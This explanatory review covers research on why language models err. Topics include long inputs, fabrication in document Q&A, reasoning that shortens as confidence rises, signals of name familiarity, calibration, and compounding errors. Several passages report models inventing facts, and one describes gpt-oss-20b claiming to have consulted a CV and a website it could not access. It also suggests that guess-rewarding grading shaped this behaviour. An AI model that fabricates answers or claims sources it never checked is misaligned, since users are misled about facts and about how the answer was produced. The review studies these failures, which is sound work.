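Accuracy fell when spaces were added in front of the evidence, which lengthens the input without moving the evidence farther from the question. It also fell when a masked gap separated the two, even though the model had nothing extra to read. Added tokens and added distance can therefore each reduce accuracy on their own. The size of the effect from masked gaps is less certain. Llama lost 50 points on programming with a masked gap but only 19 with spaces, perhaps because models never encounter such gaps in training.

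The recitation test shows that the models could find the evidence when asked to, but they may not have done so while solving the problem. Longer inputs clearly made it harder for them to use evidence they could find, though the experiment does not show at which step they went wrong.

Commercial models generally lost less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces in the input, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums and seven points in mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 gained six points in mathematics. However, Claude Sonnet's accuracy on exam questions fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. All these models are now old. The tests also measured only accuracy, so they do not show whether the models' confidence fell with it.

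### Reciting the evidence first

The remedy that Du and colleagues propose has two steps. The model first recites the relevant evidence from the long input. It then receives a fresh prompt that contains only the recited evidence and the problem. These are Mistral's results in school mathematics, with essays as filler:

| Tokens of filler | Ordinary prompt | Recite, then solve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
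| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

Recitation raised accuracy by 31.2 points at the greatest input length and by 5.6 points with no filler, so a small part of the benefit comes from something other than a shorter prompt.

The gains were smaller for GPT-4o on RULER, a standard long-context test in which the model must find an answer among many documents. Accuracy rose by two to four points on the harder of two question sets, for example from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens, but did not rise on the easier set at 128,000 tokens. The method depends on accurate recitation, because the second prompt omits any evidence the model failed to recite. Du and colleagues give no RULER results for the small open models, for which the method did worse than an ordinary prompt because those models failed to find the evidence.

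Cutting a context too short can do more harm than leaving it long. *UT-ACA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that let a model attend only to the parts of a text that best match what it is writing. On biographies of 171,000 to 400,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B with one such method was right 26% of the time when it could attend to 128 tokens, 51% with 256 and 72% with 512. The paper's own method starts with a small selection and enlarges it when a detector finds that the next word lacks support. On shorter biographies, this method was 99.1% accurate with an average of 29 tokens, compared with 91.4% for a fixed selection of 32.

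Some products now work in a similar way. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an experimental feature of Codex, the company's programming tool. In long sessions, earlier models summarised their work whenever the context filled up, and each summary could leave out details such as why a fix had failed. With the new feature, the model keeps notes and can search the earlier text for anything it did not write down.

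### Questions about people who are not in the documents

A longer context might also make a model more willing to invent answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured this in 35 open models with contexts of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Roig repeated each test eight times at each of four temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its words. Partly because of this repetition, the models processed a total of 172 billion tokens.

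The method comes from *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025). A program fills a database with invented people, companies and properties, then uses templates to turn the entries into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The database serves as the answer key, so another program can grade the answers. No model can have learned these facts in training, which is a possibility in most tests with documents.

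Some questions test for fabrication by asking for facts that the documents do not contain. Some of these ask about a person with a plausible name who appears nowhere in the documents, and the right answer is then "Unknown". Others ask for a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The fabrication rate is the error rate on these questions. The table gives selected results at whichever temperature produced the least fabrication.

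| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6% | 7.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | Not tested |

The lowest fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens was GLM 4.5's 1.19%, while every model tested at 200,000 tokens exceeded 10%. But only 11 of the 35 models were tested at 200,000 tokens, and GLM 4.5 was not one of them. All 11 fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, with increases ranging from less than one percentage point for a small Qwen model to 62 points for GLM 4.6.

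Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the pattern is less consistent. Of the 26 models tested at both lengths, 19 fabricated more at the longer one and seven fabricated less. One of those seven, Llama 3.1 8B, still lost ten points of overall accuracy.

Roig also found that a model's skill at finding facts is a poor predictor of how often it invents them. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about nine in ten questions correctly when the answer was in a single document. When there was no answer, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated one 3.4% of the time and Llama 49.5%. A test with questions only about facts in the documents would not reveal this difference.

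The study does not isolate the effect of length. Roig's earlier, smaller experiment used 110, 369 and 637 documents to reach the three lengths, so the longer contexts also contained more people and more similar records. It also shows how unreliable small samples are. Qwen3 Next's fabrication rate in that experiment fell from 40.9% at 32,000 tokens to 9.6% at 128,000, but the shorter test had only about 11 questions that measured fabrication, and the larger study found a slight rise instead.

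Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells businesses software for using AI with their own documents. The results cover no commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and nobody has replicated them with another method. The large differences between models at the same input length suggest that training can greatly reduce fabrication.

### Shorter reasoning and higher confidence

Added text can also change how models reason before they answer. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models difficult mathematics problems, either alone or after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays.

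| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |

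All five models reasoned less and became less accurate. In the two examined more closely, most of the lost accuracy was on medium and hard problems.

The plays did not seem to confuse the models. The only mentions of them in the reasoning of another model, Qwen3-32B, were short remarks that the text was irrelevant. Its reasoning up to the first candidate answer was 12% shorter than without the plays, but the part after that, where it would normally check its work, was 36% shorter.

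Another experiment tested whether the added text itself discouraged checking. The researchers took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of Shakespeare in the context. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no Shakespeare and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. With the 16,000 tokens, it also used words such as "wait" and "but" about half as often.

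They also asked the model how confident it was in these partial solutions. The table shows how often it gave the highest possible score.

| Where the partial solution came from | No added text | 128 tokens added | 16,000 tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% |
| Problem after Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% |

Each row uses the same solutions, and the Shakespeare text is irrelevant to whether they are right, so an ideal reasoner would have the same confidence in every column. Rodionov and colleagues did not compare these scores with the share of solutions that were correct, so the model may have been underconfident at first. But the solutions are equally accurate with and without the plays, so confidence that changes when the plays are added cannot match that accuracy in both cases.

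The model may check its work less because it is more confident. When the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to reasoning that Gemma 4 had written with Shakespeare's plays in its context, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% if the plays stayed in the context and to 71.8% if they were removed. The plays evidently made the check less effective.

Less reasoning does not always lead to worse answers. In the study's largest reduction, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned 74% less on graduate-level science questions when each followed an unrelated question in the same conversation. Its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%, so most of the reasoning it skipped was unnecessary.

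Length may not be the only cause. When a single message contained two mathematics problems, the models used 28% to 41% fewer reasoning tokens per problem and accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points, even though the prompt was still short. Any prompt that looks different from a single problem may reduce reasoning and accuracy to some degree.

### A newsroom test with 300 documents

Artificial filler, such as 25,000 spaces, makes a controlled experiment possible, but real prompts rarely contain it. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) used 300 documents that a journalist might collect on the proposed US ban of TikTok. About half were news articles, and most of the rest were legal documents. The study asked three products five questions, from very broad to very specific, and gave them 10, 100 or 300 of the documents. ChatGPT accepted only 100, so it was tested with just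 10 and 100.

Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google product that retrieves passages and cites them. Most errors were unsupported interpretations rather than invented names or numbers. For example, a product might present a senator's opinion as fact, or state without basis that an article was for a general audience. In one of the worst cases, ChatGPT described the ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim that does not appear in the document it cited.

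The study gives little reason to think that the amount of material mattered. Its main results do not break down the error rate by number of documents. On the most specific question, about two particular documents, ChatGPT and Gemini made errors at every size of document set they were tested on, including with only ten documents.

The test could easily have missed a small effect of length, because each product gave only five responses at each size and a single person judged them. Adding documents also did not always lengthen the context. Gemini read every document, about 923,000 tokens for the full collection, while ChatGPT and NotebookLM searched the documents and read selected passages. NotebookLM may have done better than Gemini more because of its citations than its shorter context, since ChatGPT also used retrieval and did no better than Gemini.

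### Why length might cause errors

One proposed explanation is that attention spreads over too many tokens. When a model predicts a word, an attention layer gives each earlier token $i$ a score $s_i$, which measures how well the token matches the current position. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the information $\mathbf v_i$ from all the tokens:

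$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf v_i$$

Suppose one token holds the fact the model needs and its score is 8 higher than every other token's. If there are $n$ other tokens, its weight is $e^8/(e^8+n)$.

| Other tokens | Weight of the token that matters |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 3% |

The lead would have to grow from 8 to 12.6 to keep a weight of 75% among 100,000 tokens. A real model has many attention layers and may learn to produce larger leads, so the actual loss could be much smaller.

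Zhou and colleagues name this dilution as a cause of long-context errors, but their experiments test a remedy rather than the cause. Du and colleagues' masking experiment is evidence that dilution is not the whole explanation. Masked tokens have a weight of zero, so they cannot dilute anything, yet Llama lost about as much accuracy on the sums with masked tokens as with spaces.

The position of the evidence can also matter. *Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and others, 2024) showed that models of the time had trouble using information from the middle of a long context. This effect cannot explain the results of Du and colleagues, who put the evidence at the beginning or the end, where models find it most easily.

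Training data also contains few long texts, so models may be poorly prepared to connect distant tokens. A document of $n$ tokens contains $n-d$ pairs of tokens that are $d$ positions apart. A 2,000-token article has no pairs 30,000 positions apart, and a 32,000-token report has only 2,000, compared with 31,999 pairs of adjacent tokens. Training therefore provides far more opportunities to adjust how a model connects nearby tokens than distant ones.

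The masked gaps support this explanation, because distance was the only thing that changed. An experiment by Rodionov and colleagues partly supports it. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on problems with up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The model then reasoned at almost its normal length even after 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare, so training can correct that habit. Its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8%, compared with 94.5% to 91.4% before fine-tuning. Either the fine-tuning was too brief or something else also lowers accuracy.

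Similar items can interfere with each other, as when a model takes a figure from the wrong year's financial statement. Long collections of real documents, such as the leases and staff reports in Roig's study, usually contain more similar items, so interference may explain part of the rise in fabrication there. But it cannot explain why blank spaces lowered accuracy, because they do not resemble any evidence.

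### Long-context scores in 2026

Developers often measure long-context ability with MRCR, a test in which the model reads a long artificial conversation that deliberately includes several similar pieces of writing and must reproduce a particular one. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". The hardest common version has eight similar items.

Scores on inputs of about a million tokens have risen quickly. The first three figures below are from March and come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), and the last two come from OpenAI.

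| Model | Length in tokens | Score with eight similar items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

On inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5%. The best models have therefore largely solved the problem of finding the right item among a few similar ones, even in very long inputs.

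Other models still make mistakes at much shorter lengths. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that, on Google's version of the test at 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 97.0%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra 93.5% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 81.5%. Small gaps between these scores are unreliable because the two versions of the test differ, as do the test conditions.

A model with high scores may also do worse on inputs longer than any it was tested on. GPT-5.2 scored 98.2% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but it accepted no more than 256,000. According to *Long Context Benchmarks*, the drop beyond that length became visible only when GPT-5.4 accepted longer inputs.

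MRCR measures whether a model can find and reproduce text. Llama could do this almost perfectly in the experiments where its accuracy collapsed, so MRCR scores do not show how well GPT-6 Astra would reason about a problem at the end of a million tokens, or whether its confidence would rise without good reason. The scores also do not measure fabrication, because every MRCR question has its answer in the conversation, and a model that never abstains can still score 100%.

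## How a confident fabrication forms inside the model and in its own text

Whether a model answers a question or declines depends partly on whether it recognises the name in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal signals of this recognition. They could make a model decline a question about a famous athlete, or invent facts about one who does not exist, by changing these signals. The signals appear before the model writes anything. Once it has written one invented fact, that can lead to others.

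### Signals of a familiar name

A model's internal state for each token is a vector, a long list of numbers. Ferrando and colleagues analysed these vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a program that approximates each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set:

$$\mathbf x \approx \mathbf b + \sum_j a_j\,\mathbf d_j$$

Here $\mathbf d_j$ is a direction, $a_j$ is how strongly it is active, and $\mathbf b$ is a constant. For any one token, most of the $a_j$ are zero. Many directions correspond to a recognisable concept.

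The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion weights, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for directions that, for all four kinds of name, were active on one group and inactive on the other. One direction was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The second direction was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The clearest signals were in the middle layers of the network, and Llama 3.1 8B had similar ones.

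This was only a correlation, so the researchers next changed the signals in the chat version of the model. They added a multiple of one direction to the vector for the end of the name and to those for the tokens that close the user's message:

$$\mathbf x_{\text{new}} = \mathbf x + \alpha\,\mathbf d$$

Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player the unaltered model had declined to answer about. Preventing the model from using the "unknown" direction greatly reduced refusals. The effects were smaller in the two larger models.

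The researchers found both directions in the pretrained model, which Google had not yet trained to decline questions. Post-training therefore seems to have linked refusal to an existing signal.

The signals also affect how the model looks up facts. Some attention layers carry facts from the name to the end of the question, where the answer begins, and attend more to known names. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even when the name was known, while adding the "known" direction increased it.

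The evidence about wrong answers is weaker. In an earlier Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a direction whose activity before the model began to write separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The same direction is active on news reports that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so it seems to represent missing information in general. They did not test the effect of changing this direction, so the model may not use it when deciding whether to answer.

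### From a familiar name to an invented fact

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) summarises a related mechanism that Anthropic researchers described in 2025. In their account, a chat model says by default that it can't answer a factual question, unless signals that it knows the answer switch this response off. Hallucinations occur when those signals misfire.

Such a mechanism can fail because recognising a name is different from having the fact that the user wants.

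| | Fact stored | Fact missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar name** | Right answer | Invented answer |
| **Unfamiliar name** | Needless refusal | Correct refusal |

A researcher's name may appear on dozens of papers in the training text but never beside a birthday. The name is then familiar enough to switch off the model's refusal to answer, and the model has to produce a date. The three invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation may be an example. More training text could make this problem worse, since a passing mention can make a name more familiar without adding the facts that people ask about.

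A fabrication reads as confident because only a few of its words are guesses. If a model writes that someone was born in Chicago, Illinois, it might have given "Chicago" a probability of only 15%, just ahead of several other cities. The words "was born in" were easy to predict from the question, and once "Chicago" is in the text, "Illinois" has a probability of perhaps 98%. The average probability per word could be about 85%, even though the model has little idea where the person was born.

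*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this brief uncertainty in long answers by Qwen3 models. Claude checked each factual claim with web searches. At the first token of the first unsupported claim, Qwen3-8B's uncertainty rose from the equivalent of a choice between 1.8 equally likely tokens to 4.0. Half of that rise disappeared in less than one token, and the uncertainty settled at 1.9. The difference between this model's predictions and those of a larger one, Qwen3-14B, took nearly three tokens to fall by half. The smaller model therefore became confident again while its predictions still differed from the larger model's.

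### The Bielik study

Some models carry a clear signal that a name is unfamiliar but answer anyway. Brzezinka tested four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The questions had the form "Who is Roman Lewandowicz? Answer in one sentence."

The main measure was how widely activity was spread across the neurons in one layer as the model finished reading the question. If neuron $i$ has activity $a_i$, its share is $p_i = a_i^2/\sum_j a_j^2$, and the effective number of active neurons is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. This number is 1 if only one neuron is active and 1,000 if 1,000 neurons are equally active. The entropy of these shares also rises as activity spreads out. Both measures can be computed without training examples.

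In the best layer, the better of the two measures separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00 in every group and model. Choosing the best of dozens of layers inflates this figure, but when Brzezinka shuffled the athletes' labels and repeated the search, the result rarely exceeded about 0.71. Famous athletes were also easy to distinguish from obscure real ones (0.97 to 1.00), but obscure athletes were much harder to distinguish from invented ones (0.70 to 0.82). The signal therefore mainly reflects how familiar a name is and is a poor guide to whether the person exists.

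Brzezinka also had each model answer the athlete questions five times. Claude judged the answers, first by a strict standard and then by one that allowed harmless omissions.

| Model size (weights) | AUROC, famous or invented athlete | Famous athletes always described correctly, strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
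| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The familiarity signal was already near its maximum in the smallest model, even though that model made errors in almost every description of a famous athlete. The small models often identified a person correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

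The models declined to answer twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers, two thirds of which were about obscure or invented athletes. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals and hedging, but the models could still have refused in one sentence. Given the same questions, Gemma 4 12B declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and seven of the famous ones. The difference probably comes from how the developers trained the models to respond.

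### Does the signal amount to knowing what one does not know?

The Bielik models contain information that could be used to decide when to decline a question, and in that sense Brzezinka is right to conclude that "Bielik knows what it doesn't know". But people who know that they don't know something can usually say so, and Bielik's answers almost never included such an admission. Researchers can read the signal from outside the model, but that doesn't show that the model uses it. The interventions on Gemma are better evidence of use, because changing the signal changed Gemma's answers.

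The signal is also about the athlete's name rather than any particular fact about him, so it is the same for Lewandowski's profession and his titles, though a model whose confidence matched the limits of its knowledge would be less sure of the titles. Among the famous athletes, the spread of activity did not reliably distinguish correct descriptions from incorrect ones. A classifier trained on the largest model's internal states did better, with an AUROC of 0.93, but the smaller group had only nine athletes, and similar classifiers failed on some of the other models.

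In the three larger models, comparing a model's five answers with one another predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87. But that test covered all 126 athletes, including invented ones, and almost any specific answer about an invented athlete is wrong. This made it easier than the test on famous athletes alone, so the two results don't show which method is better at finding errors about familiar people.

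Gemma 4 12B has the same weakness even though it acts on its signal. Under the strict standard, it described only seven of the famous athletes correctly every time and always declined to describe another seven. It answered at least once about each of the other 28 but was not always right.

Software could still use a familiarity signal to send questions about unfamiliar names to a search engine before the model starts to write. This would catch many fabrications about little-known people but few about celebrities.

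### Calibration over the course of a long answer

Text that a model has written becomes part of its input. A retrieved document can add new information about the world, but the model's own earlier sentences contain only what it could already recall, work out or make up. An ideal reasoner would therefore not become more confident in a guess just because it had written it down.

To test what happens over a long answer, researchers need to know whether each part of it is right. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses a program that generates tasks with exactly one correct answer and checks every part of the reply. The tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting the output of computer code and replacing each letter in a DNA sequence with its partner. The study covers more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and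 Gemini 3 Pro.

The models made more mistakes later in their answers. When Amit and colleagues measured a model's confidence by its average token probability, expected calibration error rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to above 0.5 near the end, probably because accuracy fell while the probabilities stayed high.

This rise occurs only with the raw probabilities. The researchers also replaced each confidence score with the share of similarly scored parts that were correct in the same model's other answers. With this correction, calibration error was high at the start, then fell quickly and stayed much lower. A developer who has enough answers with known results can therefore correct much of the problem. But the corrected scores were worse at ranking right parts above wrong ones, which is necessary for finding errors. Even without the correction, many models had an AUROC between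 0.45 and 0.7 within a single answer, often little better than chance.

These tasks test whether a model can follow a procedure rather than recall facts. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, provides some evidence about stated confidence in facts. Kale asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to be right on each question, both before and after they answered it. Two people sorted 200 wrong answers into three types. Hallucinated facts had the highest average confidence both before answering (84%) and afterwards (76%).

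The models were therefore overconfident before they wrote anything, and writing the answer lowered their confidence slightly. This result follows partly from the definitions, because an answer counted as hallucinated only if the model presented invented material confidently, and hedged answers were classified separately.

Kale also found a case where models were familiar with the language but misjudged whether they knew the facts. GPT-5.4's calibration error before answering rose only from 0.20 to 0.21 when trivia questions were translated into Marathi, an Indian language, but it was 0.42 on 201 questions about local news from Marathi sources. Claude's error rose from 0.07 in English to 0.12 in translation and 0.38 on the local questions. The local questions differed from the translated ones in other ways too, so their subject may not explain the whole increase.

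### Errors that lead to further errors

Wrong statements tend to come in groups, but that could be because some subjects are harder than others. Amit and colleagues tested whether one mistake directly leads to another. In the models' unfinished answers to the DNA task, they replaced some correct letters with wrong ones, or wrong letters with correct ones, and had the model write the next letter again. Each letter in this task depends only on the matching letter in the question, so an earlier mistake gives no reason for a later one.

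Planted errors lowered the next letter's chance of being right by 23 percentage points on average, and corrections raised it by 12. Errors anywhere in the answer had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters alone. The researchers estimate that, near the start of an answer, the next letter has a 92% chance of being right if all the letters before it are right and a 25% chance if they are all wrong.

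A model learns in pretraining to continue a text the way it began, and many mistakes in a text are usually followed by more, which may explain the effect. Factual errors could spread more easily than errors in DNA letters, since a wrong employer also makes a wrong city and a wrong job title more likely.

Answer length also seemed to matter. Even when the share of earlier errors was the same, the models did worse further into an answer, though 95% of this decline came within the first 67 letters. The experiment did not vary length directly, so this result is a correlation.

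Chakrabarti looked for the same pattern in factual writing, using answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

| Model | Next claim unsupported, after a supported one | After an unsupported one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

An unsupported claim raised the risk of another by a larger factor in larger models, but the largest model here was less likely than the others to make an unsupported claim after either a supported or an unsupported one. Restricting the comparison to answers that contain both kinds of claim removes some of the differences in difficulty between subjects, but parts of the same answer can still differ in difficulty, such as a stretch about a person's little-known early career.

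Chakrabarti also used a larger model to score a smaller model's possible next tokens as the smaller model wrote. At risky points, the method lowered the probability of tokens on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. This reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% in six models. But the method uses the larger model's knowledge at every such point, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier errors as the DNA experiment does.

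Repeated sampling is less useful for spotting errors that follow other errors. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when a model writes the same passage several times. It was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that came directly after another unsupported claim than for the first in a series. The later claims were also nearly four times as common as the first ones.

### Do larger models become less reliable?

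The title *Reliability Scales Inversely* and the paper's opening sentence, "Bigger language models are less reliable", go further than its results. They rest mainly on a measure called degradation, the relative rise in the error rate from the start of an answer to the end:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{p_{\text{end}} - p_{\text{start}}}{p_{\text{start}}}$$

On LongFact++, a test of open-ended questions on many subjects, degradation was 14% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 153% for the largest. But the largest model's error rate stayed lower throughout, rising from 11% to about 28%, while the smallest model's rose from 63% to about 72%.

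Chakrabarti used two other tests. In FActScore, models write biographies, and in WildHallucinations, they write about subjects from real chatbot conversations. The table gives the error rates at the start and end of an answer. The end rate is calculated from the start rate and the degradation.

| Test | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact++ | 63% to 72% | 19% to 34% | 11% to 28% |
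| FActScore | 97% to 99% | 16% to 36% | 14% to 45% |
| WildHallucinations | 89% to 92% | 54% to 70% | 45% to 85% |

The largest model did better than the smallest at both the start and the end of the answer on all three tests. Results generally improved with size, but not consistently between the two largest models. On FActScore and WildHallucinations, the 32-billion-parameter model started with fewer errors than the 14-billion one but ended with more. It also had a lower share of supported claims overall, 65% against 67% on FActScore and 37% against 42% on WildHallucinations. The overall gap on FActScore is small, and the estimates there are too uncertain to establish a difference at the end of the answer.

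Errors increased faster within the larger models' answers, and not only because any rise looks large next to a small starting rate. On LongFact++, the odds that a claim was unsupported rose by a factor of about 1.5 over an answer by the smallest model and 3.1 over one by the largest. Comparing odds accounts for how little room an error rate near 100% has to rise.

The order in which models present facts could explain some of this. A biography often begins with the best-known facts about a person and moves on to obscure ones. A larger model knows most of the famous facts, so its errors would mostly come later, while a small model would make errors from the beginning. A claim's position alone isn't enough to tell how much of the rise in errors comes from obscure facts and how much from earlier errors.

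### Longer reasoning about facts

Models that reason before they answer write a lot of text that the user may never see. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested whether more of this reasoning helps with factual questions. They gave 14 models three sets of questions, without access to documents or search, and varied how long the models reasoned. They told most of the models to answer only if they were sure.

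More reasoning brought little or no gain in accuracy for most models. For example, o4-mini's reasoning grew more than eightfold, but its accuracy hardly changed. The share of all questions answered wrongly often rose. On SimpleQA, that share rose by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

Most of the new errors (95% for gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA) were on questions that the models had declined to answer at a lower setting. Gemini 4 Carbon similarly had a higher hallucination rate at high effort than at medium. Grading that rewards guesses may have trained models to keep looking until they have an answer to submit.

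The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b shows how a model can become more confident in an answer without any evidence for it. Asked when a researcher had received an honour from AAAI, an artificial intelligence society, the model declined to answer after a short search of its memory. With more effort, it first wrote that the year was "maybe" 2005. It then mentioned checking the researcher's CV and a list on the society's website, although it had no access to either, and wrote that it was fairly sure of 2005. The answer was wrong because the model had used its own guess as evidence, and each invented detail made the next step seem better supported.

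Zhao and colleagues also report that wrong answers appeared proportionally earlier in the model's longer reasoning. On SimpleQA questions, they appeared on average 17% of the way through at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. But the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answers came after more text. They also kept returning, often with new invented details, which is stronger evidence of self-reinforcement.

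They also give a theoretical reason why reasoning cannot supply a missing fact. If $A$ is the answer to a question about an arbitrary fact, and $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another, then for a model without outside sources

$$I(A;\ \text{model's output}) \;\le\; I(A;\ \text{model's weights})$$

If the weights contain nothing about a stranger's birthday, the model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it correctly even after a million tokens of reasoning, but it can become more confident than those odds justify.

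Under the inequality, reasoning can help when the weights contain the answer or the facts needed to work it out. GPT-5's accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort on FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts, but did not rise between medium and high. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when the researchers raised their token limit from 256 to 1,024, because the lower limit had often cut their reasoning short.

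More reasoning can also lead a model to decline to answer. Longer reasoning lowered the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA by 4 percentage points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In about nine out of ten cases where it avoided a wrong answer, the model declined to answer instead of finding the right one.
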